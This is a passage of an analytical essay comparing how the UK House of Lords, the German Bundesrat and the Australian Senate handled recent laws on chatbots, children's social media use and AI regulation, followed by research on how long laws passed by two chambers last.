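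The Liberal Democrats still voted for Nash's clause to keep pressure on ministers. Dido Harding, a Conservative, also voted for it, saying she was again supporting an amendment she really didn't like to get one she did. We therefore can't infer from the 316 votes to insist on the clause that day how many peers thought it was a good law.

Five of the government's nine amendments that day were small corrections. They replaced "features or functionalities" with "functionalities or other features", or made the same change in the singular, which makes a functionality a kind of feature. Defenders of a second chamber have this sort of tidying in mind, but here the government was correcting its own text in a hurry at the end of a session.

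The two sides reached agreement on 28 April. Under the final text, as DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) describes it, ministers have three months to make a progress statement, then 12 months to make the first regulations, and six more if they miss that date. This cut the longest possible wait from 36 months to 21. Ministers also told Parliament that they would introduce some form of age or functionality restriction for under-16s whatever the consultation found. According to Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), Nash accepted this as a binding commitment and "exactly what my amendment would have achieved". But ministers' statements create no legal obligation, as DLA Piper notes, so another government could drop the promise, impose something milder and still comply with the Act.

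Claire Fox, an independent peer who opposed the ban, asked why anyone would take part in the next consultation if the answers to the current one didn't matter. Ministers had refused to put anything in the bill because it would pre-empt the consultation, but then promised its result four weeks before it closed.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026 and imposed no immediate new duties on companies. If ministers use all the time the Act allows, the first regulations will reach Parliament in January 2028, two years after peers first voted.

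### Chatbots and the Crime and Policing Act

The Crime and Policing Bill reached the Lords from the Commons in June 2025. Peers made 532 amendments to it, most of them the government's own, and ministers opposed only 27, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). The chatbot offences were among the 27.

The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and sites where people post things for one another. A chatbot that talks privately to one person can fall outside it. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron says that when a child is in trouble, Ofcom, the regulator, has no duty to take up a parent's individual complaint, and the police have nobody to pursue because they don't regard a chatbot as a person. Megan Garcia, an American whose son Sewell took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot, had come to Parliament on 5 March to speak about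 him.

Ministers agreed there was a gap. After the committee debates in the Lords, they proposed a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover illegal AI-generated content. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Cass contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26* (2026) records that Wilf Stevenson, a Labour peer, congratulated the minister on having listened in committee but thought the proposal didn't go far enough. The power is therefore probably the clearest addition the Lords stage made to the law on chatbots, even though a minister moved it.

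Kidron wanted criminal offences written into the bill itself. On 2 March she lost a vote on a narrower duty, about AI tools that could produce images of child abuse, by 121 to 145, with only 11 Conservatives on her side, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Conservatives seem to have had a free vote on 18 March, when peers backed her first chatbot offence by 203 to 148. UK Parliament's official list for that vote shows nine bishops among her supporters. Peers also approved the ministers' power that day by 83 to 64, according to UK Parliament. The bill went back to the Commons with both measures in it, though they were competing answers to the same problem.

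MPs rejected the offences on 14 April and kept the power. They offered an amendment in lieu that required a report by 31 December 2026 on progress towards using the power, unless ministers published draft regulations first.

Financial privilege came up again in the Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), which opens with a list of nine Lords amendments that engaged it. One dealt with Ofcom's enforcement of the chatbot offences, and another was the government's own power to amend the Online Safety Act. The Commons waives its privilege for amendments that it accepts, so MPs can reject one amendment because of its cost and accept another that also engages privilege.

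On 16 April Kidron asked peers to insist on her offences, calling the promised report "process not action" (transcript on Parallel Parliament). She lost by 115 to 121. Crossbenchers supported her by 23 to 2, and no Conservative voted against her, but most Conservatives didn't vote. The party breakdown in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows 123 Conservatives voting on a different amendment 24 minutes earlier. Only about 45 supported Kidron, and seven more would have been enough for her to win.

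Peers and MPs kept arguing over other parts of the bill until 27 April, and it became law two days later. The Act contains no chatbot offence. The minister, David Hanson, had promised to show draft regulations to the relevant committees, the opposition parties and Kidron before presenting them to Parliament. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) predicts that chatbot providers will face tougher conditions, but the rules depend on the regulations ministers make.

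### Would the chatbot clauses have worked?

UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* contains the full text of the offences, so readers can judge how well peers wrote them, whatever they think of the aim.

The definition of a chatbot is a reasonable first attempt. It covers generative AI systems that can produce "text, images and other content" and that mimic a human in responding to commands or holding a conversation. Read literally, the "and" excludes a program that produces only text. A court might read it more broadly, but courts usually resolve ambiguity in favour of defendants who face prison. The definition also treats a virtual girlfriend the same as a parcel company's helpdesk chatbot.

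The separate definition of a "companion chatbot" is worse. It covers any "regulated chatbot" that is designed to foster a personal connection "or which can be used in that way", and people can use almost any general chatbot in that way. The clauses also don't define "regulated chatbot", although providers of one would have had to publish annual reports.

The ministers' power did not define a chatbot. It applied to any internet service able to produce AI-generated content, and Kidron told peers that officials planned to narrow this later but couldn't guarantee that AI search would be covered. This postponed the difficulty of deciding which services to cover, but it had the advantage of letting ministers change that decision.

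The peers' clauses dealt with intent better than their critics acknowledged. Many offences that involve words depend on what the speaker meant, and a chatbot has no intentions. Clement-Jones argued in another part of the debate, published on Parallel Parliament, that a company could escape liability for that reason, even if it had designed a harmful product. Under the clauses, a prosecutor would have had to show only that someone created, supplied or made available a chatbot that produced the listed content. The accused would have had a defence if they proved that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an easy way to report bad output. Police work and safety testing were also defences.

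That structure is sensible, but it needs a precise list of forbidden content, and the list was vague. It included "tactics" for "real world violence" and anything that "encourages activity which threatens public safety". A chatbot that explains how the Normans won at Hastings is arguably providing tactics for real violence. Prosecutors would not have needed to prove intent, and the maximum sentence was five years, so developers would have had to rely on prosecutors' common sense.

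Byron Davies, for the Conservatives, asked whether the offender would be the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who pressed the publish button, the managers, the investors or the chief executive, and whether Apple would be a criminal for listing the product in its App Store. One clause partly answers his question. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or knowingly ignored it is also guilty. But the engineer and the App Store could still be liable, because "create" and "supply" are broad words.

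The peers could have used a better definition from another clause, which let people at risk of serious harm ask a court for an order. It defined the provider as whoever controls the content that the chatbot publishes, which would have excluded most engineers and probably the App Store. But that definition applied only to court orders, and the criminal offences used the word "provider" without defining it. Even Clement-Jones, who supported Kidron, wanted any regulations to spell out who has control at each stage, from the firm that trains a model to the one that puts it in an app.

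Ministers' main practical objection was about enforcement. Hanson said that criminal offences would be much less effective against foreign companies, where some of the greatest risks lie, while Ofcom can already act across borders. The peers had tried to deal with this by letting Ofcom ask a court for "business disruption measures" against an offending chatbot, which can cut a service off from its customers or its income. Hanson was still right, because these measures applied only if the offender also ran a service that the Online Safety Act already regulates. Standalone chatbots were the gap at issue, and a foreign company that offered nothing else would have escaped the measures.

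He was less convincing about how well the existing system worked. Kidron told peers that companies had paid only one fine under the Online Safety Act, of about £50,000, and new duties achieve little if nobody enforces them.

There were also plain mistakes. One clause required the risk assessment for a companion chatbot to ensure that the chatbot used language suggesting that the relationship "is or should be exclusive of other relationships". As written, a company would have failed the assessment unless its chatbot discouraged users from having other relationships, which was obviously the opposite of what was meant. Elsewhere the text refers to content "detrimental to the risks to the privacy of individuals". It also names particular organisations to which chatbots must refer people, such as the Samaritans and Childline, so an Act would need amending if one of them changed its name.

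Other Lords amendments to the bill had similar faults. One, on sharing digital fingerprints of intimate images so that websites can block further uploads, cited the Sexual Offences Act as dating from 2023 instead of 2003. Hanson pointed out that another, on penalty points for drivers who dump rubbish, amended the wrong law. Ministers accepted the idea and rewrote the amendment.

The image amendments suggest how the process works when it goes well, with peers making a demand and government lawyers writing most of the wording. Peers had asked for courts to order the deletion of intimate images after a conviction, with proof within 28 days. The government's replacement defined deletion, gave offenders until the end of any appeal to destroy the material, and required judges to give reasons if they didn't issue an order. It also mistakenly used one section number for two different offences. On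 a related demand, MPs backed a 48-hour deadline for taking such images down and criminal liability for technology executives (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

Kidron offered to perfect her chatbot text with both sides of the house over the following weeks, and asked ministers to come back with something narrower if they couldn't accept it. It is therefore a little unfair to judge the text as a finished law. But seven more votes on 16 April would have sent it back to the Commons with its errors uncorrected. Davies, who shared her aim, said that passing something because doing nothing is worse was a recipe for bad law.

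Davies disliked the ministers' power even more. British politicians call a clause that lets ministers rewrite an Act a "Henry VIII power", and he called this one "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". He warned that a later government could use it to remove rules on AI as easily as to add them. Simon Russell, a crossbencher who had served on the committee that examines ministers' regulations, said that much of what it saw was lamentable and that impact assessments were often missing. The eventual chatbot rules may be better worded than Kidron's, but Parliament will not be able to amend them.

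### Who lobbied the peers

Musicians and writers, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, gave the AI copyright dispute most of its publicity by speaking out for Kidron's amendments to a bill about customer data. The attention probably helped to keep peers voting for the amendments through May and June, but it didn't persuade MPs.

Child-safety groups influenced the drafting of the law more directly. According to the official note beneath Kidron's first chatbot offence, the offence draws on reports by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Days before the vote, the group published tests in which eight of ten chatbots would help someone plan a shooting. On 10 March, 31 organisations and individuals issued a joint statement supporting her amendment, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026), and by the day of the vote she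 could claim the support of 45 expert organisations.

Nash had a small team too. After the settlement he thanked people from Safe Screens and Health Professionals for Safer Screens, the 27 bereaved parents who had campaigned with him, and two officials in the Public Bill Office, the Lords department that helps members with amendments. Barran complained that ministers nearly always quoted the one notable charity that hadn't signed a joint statement on online safety, and seldom quoted the more than 40 that had.

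Technology companies are much less visible in these debates. Floella Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the prime minister had met the companies but not the bereaved parents. If the companies were content with the law as it stood, they had little reason to lobby peers, because ministers were already resisting the amendments. These three bills give no evidence that incumbents use the Lords to block new rules. The groups that used it wanted more regulation and were trying to get past a government majority in the Commons. If ministers propose strict rules for chatbots, the companies will have a reason to go to the Lords as well.

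The industry's case about burdens reached the public in other ways. In May 2025 Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior job at Meta, said that making developers ask every artist's permission first would kill the British AI industry if other countries didn't do the same. His argument was against compulsory licences, whereas Kidron's amendments that month would have required only disclosure, which would cost less. Developers still had good reason to resist disclosure, because a list of everything a model learned from would also identify people who might bring claims.

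## How much time the German and Australian second chambers took

British peers and MPs took 97 days from the first Lords vote to settle the under-16s clause, and they spent most of that time disagreeing. But members of a second chamber also need time to schedule, debate and vote on a bill they like. Comparing bills in the Bundesrat and the Australian Senate can separate the time spent disagreeing from the time spent on procedure. Since 2024, each chamber has dealt with a technology bill that most of its members accepted and another that they did not.

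The table counts the days between public dates. The second chamber's time runs from the first chamber's vote until both chambers had agreed on one text, so it includes mediation and any return to the first chamber. The starting points are less consistent because governments announce bills in different ways. For the German AI law, the count starts at the AI Act's deadline for EU members to name their supervisors.

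| Bill | Start of the count | Until the first chamber passed it | In the second chamber | From passage to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German online services law | Cabinet approval, 24 May 2023 | 275 days | 112 days | 40 days |
| German AI Act law | EU deadline, 2 August 2025 | 313 days | 29 days | 19 days |
| Australian misinformation bill | First draft, 25 June 2023 | 501 days | 17 days, then withdrawn | Never |
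| Australian under-16s law | Announcement, 10 September 2024 | 78 days | 2 days | 376 days |
| Australian duty of care law | Announcement, November 2024 | About 710 days | 28 days | About a year |

In four of the five cases, the second chamber took less than a tenth of the time between the starting date and the final vote or withdrawal. Preparation took far longer. The misinformation bill, for example, was introduced 445 days after its first draft and then spent 56 days in the lower house.

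These figures may understate the delay a second chamber causes, because ministers who expect trouble there may spend extra months on preparation. The dates don't show how many of the 445 days were spent on this extra preparation.

### Four weeks when the Bundesrat agrees

The EU's AI Act applies in Germany without a German law, but each member state has to decide who enforces it. The Bundestag debated the government's bill for this, the KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the next morning that the bill had passed. The Bundesrat cleared it on 10 July without mediation.

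The law took effect on 29 July. It names the responsible authorities, sets fines and includes measures to promote innovation, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That day the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks, announced it was taking up a central role in enforcing the Act.

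Germany was 361 days late by then. The Bundesrat's final stage accounts for 29 of those days. The Bundesrat also normally has six weeks to comment on a government bill before the Bundestag starts work. With those weeks included, it used at most about 71 days, a fifth of the total. The collapse of the governing coalition in November 2024 and the early election that followed probably caused more delay, because they interrupted work on an earlier draft. The lateness mattered less than it might have, since the EU has postponed some of the Act's duties.

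Comparison with other EU countries gives little reason to blame delays on the number of chambers. Denmark and Sweden each have one chamber. Denmark passed its law in May 2025, almost three months before the deadline, while a Swedish government inquiry was still finishing its proposals that autumn.

Choosing a federal regulator may have made it easier to get the Bundesrat's agreement. State governments mostly object to federal laws that cost them money or direct their officials' work, and a law that gives most of the tasks to a federal authority does less of both. In a statement reprinted in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical testing companies, welcomed having AI supervision in one place and asked for the regulator to build up its staff and procedures quickly.

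### Twelve more when it doesn't

The online services law had no such advantage. The 2017 Onlinezugangsgesetz (OZG) gave German authorities until the end of 2022 to put their services online, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. The government's amending bill replaced the states' own user accounts for citizens with a single federal one. It also gave people a right, enforceable in court, to use federal services online.

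The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 September 2023 and passed it on 23 February 2024. The Bundesrat refused its consent 28 days later, on 22 March. The wait for the AI law was almost the same, at 29 days, and 28 days is a fair estimate of the delay the second chamber adds in Germany when there is no dispute. The Bundesrat meets only every three or four weeks, and the constitution gives it three weeks to call for mediation.

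Disagreement between the chambers accounted for the remaining 84 days. Once the Mediation Committee reached a compromise on 12 June, the chambers took only two days to pass it, the Bundestag on 13 June and the Bundesrat on 14 June. The committee meets in private, much like the American state conference committees that Norris disliked.

Party politics can explain some of the disagreement. Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats formed the federal government, while state governments that included the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party held 43 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes. But state ministers also had practical reasons to object, whatever their party. State officials and local councils deliver most public services. They had already paid for their own systems and worried about the cost of replacing them.

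The compromise kept the bill's main aims. It dealt mainly with how the federal government and the states would share control, and it gave the states more say over common technical standards. This is one of the better examples of a second chamber making a technology law more workable, because those asking for changes would have to run the systems. An agency that has connected a hundred town halls to one portal knows things about standards that a federal ministry may not. However, more governments now have to agree before a standard can change, and software standards change often.

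How often the Bundesrat can hold up a bill like this depends on how many bills need its consent. A little over half did before the 2006 constitutional reform, and the share settled at a little under 40 percent afterwards. The reformers had hoped for a larger drop. The Bundestag's research service calculated in 2006 that the new rules would have cut the share to about a quarter in the previous two parliaments.

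The reform removed the need for the Bundesrat's consent when federal laws regulate how state officials do their work, as long as the states may depart from those rules. The federal government still needs consent for rules that the states may not depart from. The reform also began requiring consent for bills that oblige the states to pay for benefits or services for the public.

Digital government falls under a separate consent rule, a 2017 constitutional amendment that lets the federal government regulate shared online access to public services only if the Bundesrat consents. The Bundesrat's power over a technology bill therefore depends on the bill's subject. It can block a bill on state computer systems, but it may be able to do no more than object to one that only regulates companies.

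### Two Australian bills in the same week

In November 2024 Australia's governing Labor Party held 25 of the 76 seats in the Senate. To pass a bill, it needed the support of either the Coalition (the main opposition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties) or the Greens and at least three other senators. That month it had two bills on social media, and the Senate treated them very differently.

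The misinformation bill would have let the media regulator enforce codes of practice on platforms and fine them up to 5 percent of their global revenue. It covered content that was verifiably false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The lower house passed it on 7 November. The Coalition opposed it as a threat to free speech. The Greens thought it exempted media companies too generously and left platforms to decide what was true under ambiguous definitions. Several independents also opposed it. On 24 November the government dropped the bill, saying it could not pass the Senate.

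Senators were clearly the reason the bill failed, but they never held a final vote on it. Their formal record on the bill is thin, like that of a British bill that runs out of time.

The other bill required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised in September to set a minimum age, and the opposition had been calling for one since June. The government introduced the bill on 21 November and the lower house passed it on 27 November by 102 votes to 13. The Senate passed it the next day by 34 to 19, with amendments that the lower house accepted on 29 November.

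The Senate did hold an inquiry, but it was very short. The committee got the bill on the day it was introduced, accepted written comments for about a day, received around 15,000, held one public hearing and reported on 26 November. The title of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024) adds "Provisions" in brackets, which the Senate uses when a committee examines a bill that the lower house has not yet passed. So the inquiry added nothing to the timetable, but the committee's members could not have read more than a small sample of the comments.

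The Senate passed the bill on the same day as more than 30 others.

A parliamentary committee had just finished a longer inquiry into social media and chosen not to recommend a ban, The New Daily (2024) reported on 20 November. The committee instead wanted a "duty of care", which would require platforms to look after their users' wellbeing. The government introduced the ban anyway the next day, and the duty of care took another two years.

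Senators improved the under-16s bill in one respect, and it took them one day. Under their amendments, platforms may not insist on a passport, a driving licence or the government's digital identity system as the only way to prove someone's age. This protects adults as well as children, since everyone has to show that they are over 16.

### What the quick law left out

The under-16s law took effect on 10 December 2025, although another Senate committee had recommended delaying it until 10 June 2026 to allow time to look at compliance problems and run an education campaign for affected young people. The delay would in effect have provided some of the time that the Senate had not taken in 2024. The Australian Government (2026) replied that it had spent $20 million on a public campaign running from October 2025 to April 2026, and promised an independent review within two years of the start date.

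Platforms quickly closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, by the government's count in January 2026. But the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could not easily find out what the companies were doing. On 29 June 2026 the government introduced a bill to strengthen the law, which the lower house passed on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The bill would let the regulator compel platforms and third parties to hand over documents, and it would double the maximum penalties.

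Sarah Henderson, the Liberal communications spokeswoman, wrote that if the minister was worried about the platforms' legal tactics, the document powers should have been in the Act before it took effect. She also complained that the minister had no factual basis for claiming that platforms were shredding documents. The Nightly's *Australia social media ban* quotes both comments. Henderson had a good point about the Act, though her own party had helped to pass it in a week.

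A slower Senate might not have caught the omission. A careful committee can find a missing power to demand documents by asking how the regulator would prove a breach. But Parliament also had more than a year to add the power between passing the law and its start date, and didn't. The officials who tried to enforce the law may have noticed the problem most clearly.

The Senate then took much longer over the bill to fix the law than it had over the law itself. Its committee reported on 25 August, 55 days after the lower house's vote. According to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026), the report acknowledged concerns that the new powers were broad enough to reach children and parents, but the committee still recommended passing the bill without amendment. Eight weeks of examination led to no change in the text, whereas one day of bargaining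 in 2024 had produced the protection on identity documents.

### The duty of care bill

The bill that the 2024 inquiry wanted was slow to arrive. The government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate a duty of care. Zoe Daniel, an independent member of the lower house, introduced her own bill at the end of that year, but it lapsed, as Squire Patton Boggs notes. The government published its response to an independent review of its online safety law on 14 April 2026, according to its issues paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026).

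The process then sped up. The public had from 8 to 22 September to comment on the draft, according to the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The lower house passed the bill on 28 October, 36 days after comments closed, so it had the bill for at most that long.

The bill requires online services, including games, apps and AI chatbots, to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people are hurt. The government accepted 23 amendments in the lower house, including the clearest rule on AI, which came from Kate Chaney, an independent. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the rule as covering chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". This part of the law therefore came from the lower house,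 not the Senate. Chaney had no power to outvote the government, but she got the change partly because Albanese had said that week that children treating chatbots as best friends should be a wake-up call.

The wording is narrower than the headlines about it, because both conditions have to be met. A chatbot that tells a child it loves her would not be covered if it also encouraged her to see her friends. This makes the rule better targeted than Kidron's much broader definition of a companion chatbot, but it may be difficult to enforce. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot fosters dependence at the expense of human relationships, which takes evidence about children's lives as well as chat logs.

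The Coalition already opposed the bill when it reached the Senate. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia had objected that the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and left too much to the communications minister. Labor could still pass the bill with the Greens, whose votes were now enough to give it a majority.

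The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee had about three weeks this time. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has sections on whether the central duty is clear, which services it covers, three separate paragraphs of the definition of material harmful to children, and exceptions for religious and public health material. This is the sort of checking that defenders of second chambers describe, and the committee could not have done it in a week.

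After the committee reported on 20 November, the government dropped the minister's power to add new kinds of harm to the law and exempted small businesses and religious organisations, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026).

The exemption for small businesses looks like a straightforward improvement in the law's technical quality. Anika Wells, the communications minister, gave the website of a café or a bookkeeper as an example of what the law should leave alone, and requiring risk assessments for such sites would have wasted time. The exemption for religious organisations is harder to judge, since material published by a church can still be harmful.

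Without the minister's power, when a new product raises a risk that the list of harms doesn't mention, as chatbots did, adding it will take another bill through both houses. People who distrust ministers with power over speech will think the extra step is worthwhile. In the British dispute over chatbots, ministers kept a similar power.

The concession met one of the Coalition's main complaints but didn't win it over. On 24 November the government made a deal with the Greens. The deal let Australians sue platforms that breach their duty and created a separate complaints body for people who don't want to go to court. It also raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to that sum or up to 5 percent of global revenue. For Meta, 5 percent would be about $10 billion, roughly 90 times the original maximum. Platforms must also let users turn off algorithmic feeds and keep the switch easy to find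 (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

The Senate passed the bill on 25 November by 36 votes to 23, and the lower house agreed to the changes the same day by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law takes effect in a year. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election.

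### Better or just stricter?

Most of what the Greens won was a change of policy. The right to sue had not been left out by mistake, and people who think a regulator should handle enforcement will not see adding it as an improvement. Legal academics quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) supported the new right. Tina Popa of RMIT University said the original framework tried to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to get compensation afterwards. Aashish Srivastava of Monash University thought the right could make platforms more accountable.

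The right to sue does affect technical quality in one way, by making good definitions more important. A regulator can limit the problems a vague duty causes by publishing guidance and choosing sensible cases. Private litigants have no reason to be as careful, and judges will have to decide what the words mean one lawsuit at a time.

Several people had warned that the bill's definitions were too broad or vague. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, argued that the definitions were too broad for companies to comply with easily, and that a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. They work for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, so they were not neutral. But Henderson made much the same complaint about the definitions on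 23 November, after the committee had reported, when she said the bill rested on "undefined concepts of harm" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). The US ambassador, David Brat, objected to vaguely defined harms the day before the Senate voted.

These critics all opposed the bill, and opponents usually call a bill vague. Still, the committee had devoted whole sections of its report to the definitions, and the best-known changes that followed were to who the law covers, how people can enforce it and how much a breach costs. The Greens did get a tighter definition of content that promotes hatred of women. Wells said the definition was aimed at material that promotes violence and harassment to children, not at opinions about feminism.

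One reason for this may be that some of the Senate's reviewers were also its negotiators. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' chief negotiator, was the committee's deputy chair, as she had been for the under-16s inquiry. A senator with limited influence over a government will probably use it to seek a right to sue, which voters can understand, before using it to change the wording of a paragraph.

The companies fared badly in the Senate in this case. They and the American ambassador opposed the bill, but they could have stopped it only if the Greens had also turned against it, and the Greens wanted tougher rules. In 2024 companies that disliked the misinformation bill got the result they wanted, but the senators who opposed it had quite different reasons. So the Australian Senate can make a technology law stricter or block it, depending on which parties the government needs.

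### The number of chambers or the number of parties?

The week in November 2024 comes close to a controlled comparison, since the same senators dealt with both bills under the same rules and the results depended on the parties. The Senate added two days to the bill setting a minimum age for social media, which the two largest parties supported. It stopped the bill letting a regulator police falsehoods, which the opposition, the Greens and enough independents opposed. The bills also differed in subject, and the minimum age was more popular with voters, but that popularity was one reason the parties agreed on it.

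The second chamber did make a difference. Labor had a majority in the lower house, so without the second chamber, the misinformation bill would have become law in November 2024 with its disputed definitions. The duty of care would have become law in October 2026 with no right to sue, a maximum fine of A$109 million and a minister able to add new harms. The opposition parties held the same views in both houses, but could affect the outcome only where the government was short of votes.

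Much of that effect comes from how Australians elect the Senate, and a country can get the same effect without a second chamber. If Australia had only one house, elected by proportional representation as New Zealand's is, ministers would have needed allies there from the start. They would probably have made a similar deal with the Greens, and the misinformation bill would probably have failed sooner, without spending 56 days in a house where the result was never in doubt. Such a legislature would lose the separate second look, which took one day and produced a useful amendment in the under-16s case, and took three weeks and produced an exemption for cafés in the duty of care case.

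Germany is different because the Bundesrat represents the state governments, which have to carry out federal laws. A single national chamber, however elected, would not include the people who run the states' computer systems, though they could still give evidence to a committee or comment on a draft. The states commented on the online services law in the summer of 2023 but still refused consent in March 2024, which suggests that the power to refuse gained them more than consultation had.

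## Do AI laws passed by two chambers last longer?

If Angus Taylor wins Australia's 2028 election, he will still need the Senate's agreement to repeal the duty of care law, so the law could survive even if it works badly. Even so, how long laws last is worth measuring, and several researchers have measured it for laws passed by the US Congress.

### Disagreement at passage and afterwards

Later Congresses rewrite some major American laws within a few years and leave others in their original form for decades. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, tested whether political conditions at the time of passage explain the difference. They examined whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones.

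This counts against the idea that a bill lasts longer if it has had to satisfy two chambers that disagree. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can entrench the policy it wants and protect it from later change. Many supporters of a bill full of concessions may also hope to revise it. But their measure counts every change as a departure from the original bargain, whether Congress strengthened a law because it was working or gutted it.

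Repeals follow a different pattern, which Ragusa and Birkhead studied in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* by building a database of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals came in bursts, when a united party took control of Congress after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of repeal changes with political conditions and can include laws still in force when the data end.

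The risk of repeal rose as Congress moved away from the views of the coalition that had passed the law, and fell as the House and Senate moved further apart. So disagreement between the chambers seems to make a law less stable if it exists at passage but more stable if it arises later. The gridlock interval predicts the effect of later disagreement, but the protection disappears if an election moves both chambers to the same side of the law.

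*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked spending on every domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, which captured cuts and closures that never required a formal repeal. Programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created. That fits the findings on repeal and suggests that elections matter a good deal to a programme's survival, however carefully it was drafted.

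Careful work does seem to help laws last, though. *The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation, covers 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012. The most durable provisions had been through long deliberation and usually several committees in both houses. Congress had voted on them before the last moments of a session and already had experience in the subject. These are correlations, and legislators may deliberate longest over subjects likely to last anyway. Still, they offer some support for the view that a second review makes laws more stable, provided that members do it carefully.

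Congress has had two chambers since 1789, so none of the four studies can show how long the same laws would have lasted with one chamber. Vatter did compare countries, and found that two chambers did not make political systems more stable.

### Eight AI measures

There are too few AI laws for a survival analysis, but their early histories are still worth comparing. The example from Nebraska, the only American state with a single chamber, is a narrow law that stops health insurers from refusing treatment based solely on an algorithm.

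| Measure | Chambers | Introduced | Passed | In force | First postponement or major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | One | Mid-2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Additions took effect 21 July 2026 |
| Nebraska, AI in health insurance | One | January 2025 | Mid-2025 | 1 January 2026 | None before it took effect |
| Colorado, AI Act | Two | 10 April 2024 | 8 May 2024 | Never | Postponed August 2025, replaced May 2026 |
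| Italy, Law 132 | Two | May 2024 | 17 September 2025 | 10 October 2025 | None before it took effect |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Two | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | Fully, 1 September 2025 | None before it took full effect |
| New York, RAISE Act | Two | March 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Due 1 January 2027 | Rewritten in early 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | Parliament and Council | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024, in stages | Main duties postponed in 2026 |
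| Brazil, AI bill | Two | May 2023 | Senate only, 10 December 2024 | Still waiting at the end of 2025 | None |

Excluding the EU and Brazil, both single-chamber laws and two of the four two-chamber laws took effect on the date their legislators had planned. This is almost no evidence in favor of single chambers. If the number of chambers made no difference and any four of the six laws were equally likely to start on time, the four would include both single-chamber laws 40 percent of the time.

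The laws differ more obviously in how much they demand of companies. Japan's law sets up a government headquarters for AI policy and asks companies to cooperate, with no penalties if they don't. Nobody has much reason to lobby to postpone such a law. Italy's law leaves many of its details to later government decrees, and most of the heavy duties on Italian companies come from the EU's AI Act.

Italy's Senate wanted AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, but the second chamber to consider the bill, the Chamber of Deputies, removed that rule in June 2025. The bill then had to return to the Senate, which took another 84 days, including the summer break, to approve it. The server rule could have caused trouble later because few public bodies could easily move their software, so the second chamber may have made the law more durable.

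### Colorado's first law

Colorado's AI Act is the best-documented failure in the table. The state's legislature has two chambers with almost equal powers, and Democrats controlled both in 2024. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone sponsored the bill. It started in the Senate, so the House was the reviewing chamber.

The bill covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies using these systems also had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They had to tell people when a system was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and let them appeal decisions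 that went against them.

The Senate had the bill for 23 days and passed it by 23 votes to 11 on 3 May 2024. The House had five days and passed it by 41 to 22 on 8 May, the final day of the session. By the standards of the Texas dissertation, the law was unlikely to last long, because it was the first of its kind in the country and legislators finished it at the last moment.

### What the House knew

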